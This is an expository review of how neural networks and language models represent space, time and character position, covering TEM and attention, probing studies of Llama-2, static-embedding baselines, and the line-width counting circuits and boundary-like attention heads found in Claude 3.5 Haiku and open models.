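*w*ₛ = exp(β *g*ₜ · *g*ₛ) / Σᵣ exp(β *g*ₜ · *g*ᵣ)

The number β controls how strongly the softmax favors the best match. In the room, the matches are 2 for the lamp, 1 for the chair, 1 for the clock and 0 for the plant. Direct weighting gives the lamp half of the total and the chair and clock a quarter each. With β = 3, the softmax gives the lamp 91%, the chair and clock 4.5% each and the plant 0.2%. TEM instead sharpens its answer by running the memory's output through the same connections several times until it settles on one stored pattern.

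The TEM-transformer, or TEM-t, keeps the softmax and differs from a standard transformer in three ways. It computes queries and keys only from the positional encoding, and values only from the object. It can attend only to earlier moments. It computes its positional encodings from learned action tables, using the same equation as TEM's structural code. A second attention head handles the correction by landmarks, with objects as query and keys and structural codes as values.

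TEM-t also developed grid-like units. It learned from far fewer examples than TEM and was still ahead when the researchers stopped training it at 20,000 updates, whereas they trained TEM for up to 50,000. They do not call this a fair comparison, because they had not optimised TEM's older code for speed.

Place cells may also hold the softmax weights, with one neuron for the weight *w*ₛ of each stored moment. Such a neuron would be active only near the place where TEM stored that moment, and in another environment it would represent an unrelated place, like a place cell that remaps. A drawback is that the hippocampus would need a new neuron for every memory. Random reassignment also cannot fully explain remapping, given the tie between place cells and the grid. Whittington and colleagues suggest that other hippocampal cells inherit their firing directly from the grid and so keep their relation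 to it.

### Where the likeness ends

The derivation is exact only for a simplified TEM that reads its memory in a single step without nonlinearity, and even then the softmax replaces TEM's own weighting. More importantly, it compares the equations of two designs and provides no evidence about what a trained language model has learned. Whittington and colleagues make this point too, and base their argument on the mathematics, not on the similarity of the units.

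Standard language models differ from TEM-t in how they represent position, which is the part that matters most for the analogy with grid cells. They assign position by a fixed rule that depends only on where a token stands in the text, so the tenth token has the same position whatever the first nine were. In TEM-t, position depends on the preceding actions, so four moves can lead back to the start. A language model's queries and keys also usually depend on the content of the tokens, whereas those of TEM-t depend only on position. Text also lacks labelled actions. The 2021 paper suggests that grammar could play the part in language that layout plays in space, but it reports no experiment on language.

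People with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, so if transformers resemble anything in the brain's language system, it is more likely to be in the cortex than in the hippocampus. Whittington, Warren and Behrens propose that short-term memory cells in the cortex could play the role of the hippocampal ones.

TEM is also an incomplete account of the entorhinal cortex. Its structural part is a recurrent network trained with backpropagation, so it does not explain how real grid cells would do the computation, as *Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026) points out. Attractor networks are closer to real grid cells, but most of them confine activity to a two-dimensional torus, and abstract relations may need more dimensions.

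Recent work has tested learned positions more than the likeness to the brain. *MapFormer* (2025) identifies a practical obstacle in TEM-t, which must update its positions one step at a time. Standard transformers process a whole training text at once, which is much of the reason they can learn from so much text. MapFormer therefore uses a different method to make positional encodings depend on the input, aiming to learn cognitive maps at larger scale. It also notes that researchers know little about which structures such models can learn.

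*PaTH Attention* (2025) applies a related idea to language. Each token contributes a matrix that depends on its content, and the model multiplies these matrices along the text, so the relation between two positions depends on the tokens between them. The matrices are similar to TEM's action tables, with words in place of actions. Their order generally matters, as it does for family relations. A version that can also discount earlier tokens did well at language modelling. This suggests that content-dependent position is useful for language, but the model wasn't designed to resemble the hippocampus, and its success isn't evidence that it does.

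He and Wu keep the link to the brain but question the softmax. In their machine, a lookup returns the most recent record stored at exactly the current value of the cyclic position code. In the room example, it would return only the lamp, without the 4.5% contribution from the chair. They argue that a graded match gives the network information about how far apart two positions are, and that longer texts contain distances the network has not seen before. One transformer reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but was at chance by length 50. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, their machine solved five benchmark tasks at greater lengths, including binary addition, that no standard transformer solves at those lengths.

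## Decoding real places and dates from language models

The comparison of TEM with attention does not show what a language model learns about space from ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama-2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. They assembled six lists of names, ran each name through the model, and stored the residual stream at the name's last token. They then used linear probes to estimate the location of each place, or the date of each person or event, from these activations.

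### Fitting the probes

The stored vectors form a table *A* with one row per name and one column for each number in the residual stream (4,096 in the smallest model). A second table *Y* holds the true latitudes and longitudes. The probe's weights *W* are those that minimise

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise memorise the names it was fitted on. Gurnee and Tegmark scored each probe on names they had left out of the fitting, using

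*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose three test places lie at latitudes 60, 40 and 20, and the probe predicts 55, 42 and 26. The squared errors add up to 65 and the squared distances from the average add up to 800, so *R*² is 1 − 65/800, or about 0.92. A probe that always predicted 40 would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

| Names | Number | What the probe estimates | *R*², Llama-2 7B | *R*², Llama-2 70B |
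|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

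Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones (0.93 against 0.91 for world places in the largest model). Putting a question about the location before the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens there lowered the scores.

*R*² measures a probe's error relative to how spread out the places are. Across the whole world, a probe can miss by hundreds of kilometres and still score 0.9, but in New York City the same model's errors are much larger than the distances between schools.

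### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could succeed even if the model had no map. Suppose the residual stream has one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan", and so on. A probe can give the French direction a weight of 46 and the Japanese one a weight of 36, and output roughly the right latitude for French and Japanese towns. The geography would then be in the probe's weights, learned from the coordinates it was fitted on.

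Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model represents location itself by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance is 0.5, and lower is better. For the largest model, the share was 0.07 when no country was left out and 0.16 for a country the probe had never seen. The probe tended to put the unseen country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, since a hierarchy of larger regions could produce the same result.

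Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well country labels alone predict location. Predicting each place's position as the average position of its true country gives an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the scores for Llama-2. For historical figures, predicting dates from the century alone gives an *R*² of 1.00 after rounding. A score of 0.9 is therefore compatible with a model that sorts names into countries, imperfectly, and does not represent how the countries are arranged.

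### The same probes on static word embeddings

Barenholtz's main experiment replaced the language model with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. The vector for a name is the average of its words' vectors, and no network processes the name. The experiment used Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures, with the same split between fitting and testing. Three standard sets of embeddings reached an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 and 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-2 in Gurnee and Tegmark's results.

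A probe can predict longitude from the associations between words in the embeddings, even though the embeddings are learned without coordinates. Vectors for the names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and vectors for the names of western places are closer to those for American universities.

Llama-2 is clearly better than the static word vectors, and Barenholtz found that most of its advantage comes from placing names in the right country or century. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the sets of static vectors. Within centuries, no method put people in a meaningful order (the highest correlation was 0.12).

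Part of the remaining gap comes from identifying who or what a name refers to. An average of word vectors is the same for every place named Springfield. Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. The table covers only the items that have such a vector, and these items are easier for every method.

| | Places, *R*² (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error | Year of death, *R*² | Year of death, median error |
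|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Measured by *R*², the article vectors match Pythia, a smaller language model, on places and Llama-2 on dates. Their typical error on places is still twice Pythia's and three times Llama-2's. The two measures can differ because *R*² depends mostly on the largest errors. The comparison also favours the article vectors, because each one already identifies which place is meant and the datasets come from the text they were trained on.

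When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position. With whole periods held out, the article vectors scored −0.27 and both sets of word vectors also scored below zero, but Pythia reached 0.11 and Llama-2 0.19. So the language models have a little of the timeline-like structure that the static vectors lack.

Llama-2's activity contains some geographic detail that the static vectors do not supply. Barenholtz removed from the activity everything that a linear map could predict from the country, and *R*² fell to about 0.01. A new probe on what was left still ordered places within their countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude. Removing the static vectors' contribution as well lowered the correlation only to 0.46.

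Barenholtz's experiment shows that a high probe score isn't enough to infer an internal map. It doesn't show that there is no map, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that it does. The largest model tested has 7 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't cover Gurnee and Tegmark's other four datasets or their findings about single units.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, generalizes this concern, arguing that each score should be compared with a floor, which simple inputs already achieve, and a ceiling, which the full input allows. The useful number is the share of that range the score covers, (*R*² − floor)/(ceiling − floor). If the best static embeddings set the floor at 0.59 and the ceiling is 1, Llama-2's 0.88 covers about 70% of the range. Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies, including the one on geography, against a floor computed from the input text. Some of their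 claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

### Why word statistics contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why counts of neighbouring words can yield a map. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the gap between them, so April and May are related much as September and October are. The same is roughly true of years and places.

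Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur close together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ their separate probabilities. Embedding methods such as word2vec approximately compress a table with the entries

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

which are positive for words that occur together more often than chance. If *M*ᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between *i* and *j*, its principal components are waves, for the same reason as in networks trained on evenly spaced place-like targets. The vector for month *x* is then, up to a constant factor,

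( *a*₁cos *k*₁*x*, *a*₁sin *k*₁*x*, *a*₂cos *k*₂*x*, *a*₂sin *k*₂*x*, … )

where the first pair goes round once a year, the second twice, and so on. For word pairs whose association fades exponentially with distance, *a*ₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²*k*ₙ²)), where σ sets how slowly it fades and *k*ₙ = π*n* if the year runs from −1 to 1. With σ = 1, the second and third waves are about a half and a third as large as the first. The months therefore lie on a circle with smaller ripples. Years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open, rippled curve, and places form a curved sheet. A probe can recover a coordinate by adding up waves until they approximate a straight line.

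This also suggests why the result is a map rather than a lattice like a grid cell's. A lattice needs an intermediate wavelength to be the strongest, and the inhibited surrounds made it so in the trained navigators. In text, the association fades with distance, so the longest wavelength is the strongest. Karkada and colleagues mention grid cells as a possible application, but by their formulas ordinary text would not produce them.

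The proof applies to word embeddings and assumes both the symmetry and evenly spaced words. In Wikipedia, the symmetry holds only approximately. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars. One simplifying assumption about the table also fails, and the paper offers a weaker substitute.

For language models, the evidence comes from comparing the shapes of observed and predicted components. Karkada and colleagues examined months, years and US states in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and states in a related model that turns sentences into vectors. The main components resembled the predicted ones. To fit the states, they chose the two parameters by eye and set aside Gemma's first component because it reflected the number of tokens in a state's name.

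The researchers also removed all pairs of months from the table of word co-occurrences, and embeddings of moderate size still placed the months on a circle. Other words still indicate the time of year, since "ski" tends to appear with December and "beach" with August. But this experiment changed only the statistics behind word embeddings. The researchers did not retrain a language model on altered text, which would directly test where the model's circle comes from.

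The argument weakens Gurnee and Tegmark's initial contrast between superficial statistics and a model of the world. If word statistics reflect the layout of the world, a system that learned only those statistics would also learn part of that layout.

*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (November 2026) argues that co-occurrence cannot be the whole explanation. It compared models tuned on locations given as text with models tuned on a continuous encoding of location. If co-occurrence were the whole explanation, text should have worked better, but the continuous encoding often led to lower probe errors, especially in the middle and later layers. However, the tuning supplied the locations, so the result is more about what a model can learn from coordinates than what it learns from ordinary text.

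### Decodable and used

A probe can decode information from a model without showing that the model uses it. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear probe recovered the coordinates of Manhattan street intersections from a transformer's features with an *R*² of 0.988. The same probe scored 0.53 on a copy of the network with random connections, which is a high baseline. The paper gives evidence that the model uses other spatial information, but does not show that the model uses these coordinates.

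To test whether Llama-2 uses the place and date information that probes decode, Gurnee and Tegmark searched it for single units whose connection weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found some whose activity follows location or date for every kind of name in a dataset, and called them "space neurons" and "time neurons". They then gave the 7-billion-parameter model the name of a song, film or book followed by the beginning of a year ("19"), and fixed the activity of one time neuron at different values. This changed the predicted decade in all three cases.

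They then set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for the words in Wikipedia that the model predicted worse as a result. For one space neuron, these were mostly codes for tropical climates. For another, the most common was "Europe", after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". Static embeddings cannot produce results like these because they have no behaviour to change. But the paper lists only the ten worst cases per neuron, and a neuron that matters for the word "Europe" may encode which region a place belongs to rather than its position.

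The same doubt applies to a larger test. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, worked with two models of under 2 billion parameters and used a probe to shift the activity for a city's name. The models became better at naming the city's country when the shift was towards its true coordinates, and worse when it was away from them. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, treats this as the right kind of evidence, because changing how well the activity corresponds to the world also changes the answers. But the models only had to name countries, so a model that represented each country as a separate direction in its activity, without a map, would also pass. Asking which of two cities in the same country lies further north would distinguish these possibilities.

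Other interventions have been cruder or have concerned other kinds of space. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) took a model's activity for a picture of the Step Pyramid in Egypt and replaced half of the geographically informative part with activity from a picture of the Trevi Fountain. The model then placed the pyramid in Rome, though longer answers became unstable. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) steered a model along directions decoded for object positions, which changed its answer to the intended one in 74.3% of cases. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions, but for relations such as "to the right of" and not for remembered geography.

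### Geographic features and smaller models

Researchers train probes to predict a place's coordinates. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, instead tested whether neighbouring places produce similar activity, whatever the pattern. They gave Mistral-7B about 20,000 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four US states, and scored each unit by Moran's *I*, which is higher when neighbouring places have similar values. A unit with activity 1, 1, 0, 0 across four towns in a row scores 0.33, and one with activity 1, 0, 1, 0 scores −1.

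Across three layers, 1,841 units (15%) scored at least 0.3, but most of those examined mixed unrelated areas, such as New York State and Northern Ireland. A sparse autoencoder gave cleaner results. One feature was active for southern Italy, another for Wales, and another for large cities on both sides of the Atlantic. Of the 32,768 features, 99.5% were never active for any place name. Of the 150 or so that were, 67 (more than 40%) passed the spatial test. The prompts named the province, state or country, so the Welsh feature may respond to the word "Wales". The southern Italy feature is more interesting because no prompt mentioned southern Italy.

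Decoupes and Guille, in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, trained probes on 100 French cities and tested them on 900 others, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy generally improved with model size up to 32 billion parameters. The largest models were run only in compressed form, with 4 bits per parameter, and did no better than uncompressed models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Asking for the city's coordinates in the prompt improved accuracy considerably, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark found that prompts made little difference. The results may differ because Decoupes and Guille probed the last layer, where the activity has to be used to predict the next word.

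When asked for coordinates directly, several Mistral and Llama models also could not produce negative longitudes, so they placed cities in Brittany, west of the Greenwich meridian, at mirror-image positions to the east. This error may arise only when the model writes the number, in which case a probe would not reveal it.

Like the models Barenholtz studied, larger models can locate places roughly. *GPSBench* (2026) tested 14 models on matching coordinates to places. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) got the country right 96.5% of the time and the city 23%, while GPT-5.1 scored 81% and 13%. Adding noise to the coordinates changed the scores little, so the models were probably not relying on memorised pairs of coordinates and place names.

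### Names and places

A place cell fires because the animal is in a particular place, whereas the activity decoded in these experiments occurs because the text contains a name. Since changing the prompt hardly affected the results of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, "Paris" presumably yields much the same coordinates whether the text is about a visitor standing in the city or someone in Tokyo remembering it. A rat's place cells would mostly distinguish those two situations. Similarly, the probe for dates decodes the year Cleopatra died, while a time cell marks how many seconds have passed in the current wait. Activity that tracked the reader's current position in a described maze would be more like that of a place cell.

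Place cells remap between rooms, whereas in Llama-2 the same pair of directions encodes location across the whole world, and largely across different kinds of place. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a category, such as natural landmarks, out of the training data, the probe's error rose only from 0.11 to 0.15. An animal's grid cells change their activity as it moves, but no input in these experiments corresponds to moving, say, from Paris towards London.

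Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model represents a place as a combination of nearby reference points at several scales, from continents down to neighbourhoods, and that sparse autoencoders might find these points. Such a representation would resemble a population of place cells with fields of very different sizes. The southern Italian feature fits this conjecture at the scale of a region, but a test would need features that cover the map at several scales, and De Sabbata and colleagues found too few to tell.

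## Place-like and boundary-like features in a language model that counts characters

The closest thing a language model has to a position is the point it has reached in the text, and it must track that point precisely to predict some kinds of text. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts them must also predict where each line ends.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters and leaves room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the correct continuation is a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin",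 which would fit.

A person can see whether the word fits, but the model receives only a list of token numbers, which do not include the tokens' lengths. It has to infer the limit from the earlier lines, which are 49 and 47 characters long. It must estimate the current line's length, the usual line width, the room left and the length of a word it has not yet written. Gurnee and colleagues tested the model on prose they had rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

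### Ten features for the character count

The researchers used a sparse dictionary with 10 million features. Ten of these, in the model's early layers, respond to the number of characters since the last newline. At the word "called", two are active, one covering counts of about 35 to 55 and the other about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strength gives the count more precisely than either does alone. The firing fields of place cells on a narrow track overlap in much the same way. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges, just as time cells with later peaks fire for longer.

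A linear probe recovers the count from an early layer with an *R*² of 0.985, but the model represents the count along a curve rather than a single direction. Averaging the residual stream over all tokens with the same count gives 150 vectors, one for each count from 1 to 150. These vectors lie along a curve in a six-dimensional subspace that holds 95% of their variance. In the first three dimensions, the curve resembles a helix. The ten features point to places along it, and mixing neighbouring features reproduces the whole curve with only slight kinks.

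Two experiments tested whether the model uses this curve. First, the researchers ablated the curve's main dimensions in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. Second, they replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" example. If *a* is the original activity and μ₄₂ and μ_c are the average vectors for 42 characters and for some other count *c*, the new activity is

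*a*′ = *a* − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this change in three neighbouring layers, at the last two tokens. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line, although the text was the same.

### Why six dimensions, and why the curve ripples

If the model stored the count along one direction, the vectors for 41 and 42 would differ only in length. A transformer rescales its vectors before each layer uses them, which removes much of that difference, and fitting 150 distinguishable lengths into the remaining range would leave neighbouring counts too close together. Comparing the count with the line width would also fail. Attention compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, and with one entry each, the product does not peak at the edge of the line. A count of 42 gives 2,100 on a 50-character line and 4,200 on a 100-character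 line, although the second line has far more room left.

At the other extreme, the model could give each of the 150 counts its own direction, at right angles to all the others. This would use up many dimensions that the model needs for other things. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 140, so a slight error in the count would produce an unrelated vector. The model's early estimates are typically about 5 characters off, so it needs a code in which nearby counts have similar vectors.

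The ideal code would make each count similar to its neighbours and unrelated to distant counts. Packing this pattern into a few dimensions produces ripples in the similarities. For example, suppose 12 counts are arranged in a ring, and each vector should have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the neighbour on each side and 0 with all the others. Matching this pattern exactly takes 11 dimensions. The second row of the table is the best approximation in five dimensions, rescaled so that each vector again has a similarity of 1 with itself.

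| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 dimensions | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The ideal similarity pattern depends only on the number of steps between two vectors, so its components are waves, as in the networks trained on evenly spaced place-like targets. The best approximation keeps the slow, strong waves and drops the fast, weak ones, which are needed for a narrow peak. Without them, the similarity falls below zero and then rises again, and the curve through the vectors bends back and forth. Engineers call this fall and rise ringing.

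Gurnee and colleagues found that the similarity between Claude's representations of two character counts falls as the counts get further apart, becomes negative and then turns positive again. They got the same result in a simulation without language. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and let each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve. The ripples are therefore a sign that many values share few dimensions, and would be expected in any system with that constraint, whether or not it resembles a brain.

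Building the curve from waves also lets a single matrix slide the whole curve along itself, moving the vector for each count onto the vector for a count a few characters higher. Dorrell and Whittington require the same property of a code for path integration, and most curves that wind tightly through six dimensions lack it. The wave description is only approximate in Claude because it leaves out the widening at higher counts, but it explains at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions.

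### Attention heads that respond near the edge

The model stores the length of each finished line at the newline token that ends it, on a second curve with its own set of features. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this length with the current character count to determine how close the current line is to the edge.

In the residual stream, the direction for a count of 50 is more similar to the direction for a width of 50 than to the direction for any other width, but the match is weak. Gurnee and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A boundary head multiplies the count by its query matrix and the width by its key matrix before comparing them, which raises the best similarities to nearly 1. These best matches occur where the count is slightly smaller than the width.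 In a randomly chosen head from the same layer, the count and width directions are almost unrelated after the same multiplication.

A simplified version with a single circle shows why one head can work for every line width. Suppose each character corresponds to 2 degrees, and the head rotates the count forward by 16 degrees, or eight characters. A count of 42 moves from 84 to 100 degrees, which is the angle for a width of 50. A count of 72 moves from 144 to 160 degrees, the angle for a width of 80. The head therefore attends to the newline most strongly when eight characters are left, however long the line is. With a single circle, though, the match fades slowly, and at a count of 10 on a 50-character line it is still 0.44. The faster waves in the real curve make the match fade sooner, and the softmax suppresses the small extra matches caused by ringing.

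A single head still can't measure the distance, because one of the boundary heads gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. The model has three such heads in the same layer, each rotating the curve by a different amount, so each responds most strongly at a different distance from the edge. Their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters left, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance. Ablating those two dimensions again harmed mainly the prediction of newlines, and substituting a different number of characters left changed whether the model broke the line in the "aluminum" example.

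Boundary cells also come in families tuned to different distances from a wall. The heads' tuning can be measured directly from their attention to the newline, so this similarity does not depend on a dictionary of features.

### The decision as a linear split

The model must also determine whether the next word fits on the line. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the likely next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so they behave like the two axes of a graph. The "aluminum" example is at 8 on one axis and 10 on the other. Points where the word is longer than the space left all lie on one side of the diagonal, and a weighted sum is enough to determine which side a point is on.

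Gurnee and colleagues derived such a split from averaged activity and applied it to real text in three dimensions. It reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a random token that should be followed by a newline scores higher than a random token that should not. Some of the errors arise because the researchers used the actual next word, which is not always the word the model expected.

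Individual features also reflect the decision whether to break the line. One kind is active only when the expected word would overrun the line, and it raises the probability of a newline. Another is active only when the word just fits, and it lowers that probability. The researchers compared the model's predictions with those for the same text without newlines and found that the model does not simply give the newline all the probability of words too long to fit.

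### How the heads estimate the count

Several heads in the first two layers together estimate the character count. Each head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. A token averages a little over four characters, so the heads can estimate the line's approximate length from the number of tokens since the newline. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over up to eight more. While it attends only to the newline, its output indicates about 16 characters. Once the newline is out of range, its output indicates about 48. The head then adjusts the estimate for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

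Other heads switch at other points, and the sum of their outputs forms the curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

The researchers used this mechanism to fool the model. Some of the heads that attend from one newline back to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in files that list code changes. Counting from the marker may be sensible in such files. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model stopped predicting the line break reliably.

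Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline (0.79 in the original text) only moderately. A few, nearly all code symbols or separators such as ">>" and "||", lowered it a great deal, and the sequences that drew the most attention from the counting heads tended to lower it the most. The same method also misled the model when it had to identify the shorter of two lines. They call these cases "visual illusions" but do not claim that human illusions work the same way. The experiment is stronger evidence than the analogy because it confirmed a prediction that follows from the proposed mechanism.

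### The same curve in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, T-Tech, 2026) looked for the curve in models whose weights anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline at the right place. GPT-2 models scored 12 to 20%, while Google's Gemma 2 models scored 71 to 78%. Model family mattered more than size, as a Pythia model with 410 million parameters scored 64% and the largest GPT-2 scored 20%. This suggests that a model needs wrapped text in its training data to do the task well.

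The better models had a smooth curve for the count, and features along it whose activity peaked at particular counts. For example, one feature in Llama-3.1-8B was most active near 62 characters, and one in Gemma-2-9B near 69. However, the probes worked best in layers 3 to 18 rather than in the first layers, and in the stronger models three dimensions held 94 to 98% of the variance, so these curves ripple less than Claude's. These measurements do not show that the models use the curve.

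Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the curve's three main dimensions raised the average error in placing a newline from 7.6 to 22.5 characters on 150-character lines, while ablating three random dimensions had no effect. They then trained a small set of added weights to bring the count vectors closer to an ideal helix, without training on the model's output. This reduced the average error on lines of up to 300 characters from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training on the correct newlines.

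The helix explains only part of the improvement. Training the model so that a single linear probe could read out the count, without imposing a particular shape, already reduced the error to 7.9. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so the training must also have improved other parts of the activity. The ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance in the helix coordinates at counts of 20 to 150, but for 18% when the range extended to 300, because the model's curve does not make a second turn and so does not repeat as a grid-like code would.

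*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a 2026 conference paper by Chaudhari, examines how such a curve forms during training in a small transformer that learned to break lines of synthetic text at one fixed width. The curve appeared fairly abruptly, at the same time as accurate line breaks. Ablating the subspace for the count had no effect early in training, but did more damage as the curve took shape. Chaudhari describes the transition as an escape from a saddle, a point where the error is nearly flat except in a few directions along which it can fall. The escape happened later when the network's initial weights were smaller.

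### Counting down words, brackets and table rows

Boundary heads are useful for more than line breaks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a set number of words that ended in a given word. Three heads in one layer read the target length from the request. The first responded most strongly early in the sentence, the second in the middle and the third just before the end. The curves for the target length and the current position lined up the same way as in Claude and had the same ringing.

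The same heads work when the text never mentions a length. In one test, the prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activity at the closing marks of the first two strings with activity from a prompt whose strings had only 10 to 24 characters. The model then ended the third string at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as when the prompt had short strings from the start. Probes built from the heads' output were also active near the ends of DNA sequences, haiku, cells in text tables and tweets quoted in news articles. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show the range of uses but not how often the heads matter.

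Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They fitted probes, averaged the activity for each value and counted how many dimensions were needed to explain 90% of the variance between the averages.

| Quantity | Probe score on new examples | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Column in a table (0–8) | 98% or more correct | 1 |
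| Depth of nested brackets (0–10) | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Indentation of code (0–5) | 94–95% correct | 2–3 (1 in Qwen's middle layers) |
| Row in a table (0–14) | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten (0–8) | *R*² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

They conclude that a quantity forms a clean curve with place-like features when the model can compute it from the current token, and a less orderly shape when the model has to combine distant tokens or interpret a meaning. Number size is the clearest example of a quantity that didn't form a clean curve. Many features responded most strongly to certain sizes, but none rose or fell steadily with size, and the averages followed no clear order.

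The evidence for place-like features is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The single dimension for bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B mostly separates depth 0 from all the others, and depths 2 to 10 have nearly identical vectors. Of the three features that Bassi and Tomar picture, one is active only at depth 0, one rises steadily and one peaks at the greatest depth, so none peaks at an intermediate depth. The bracket probe was correct on at least 99% of the examples used to fit it but on only slightly more than 50% of new ones. Bracket depth also depends on every earlier bracket, so it is an odd example of something that can be determined from the current token.

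Models differ in how much their heads rearrange these quantities. Bassi and Tomar scored each head by one minus the correlation between the distances among values before and after its query table. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. Qwen's heads kept the indentation levels in order, as boundary heads would, but scrambled the order of number sizes. Replacing the three main directions of each quantity severely reduced the probes' accuracy, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether it changed what the models wrote.

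The models do not seem to have one general counter. According to *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026), each ordered concept in a large language model occupies its own subspace, with no shared direction for order. The shared countdown heads are compatible with this because they compare a position with a target in several kinds of text but do not have to represent months or object sizes.

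### Where the likeness to neurons stops

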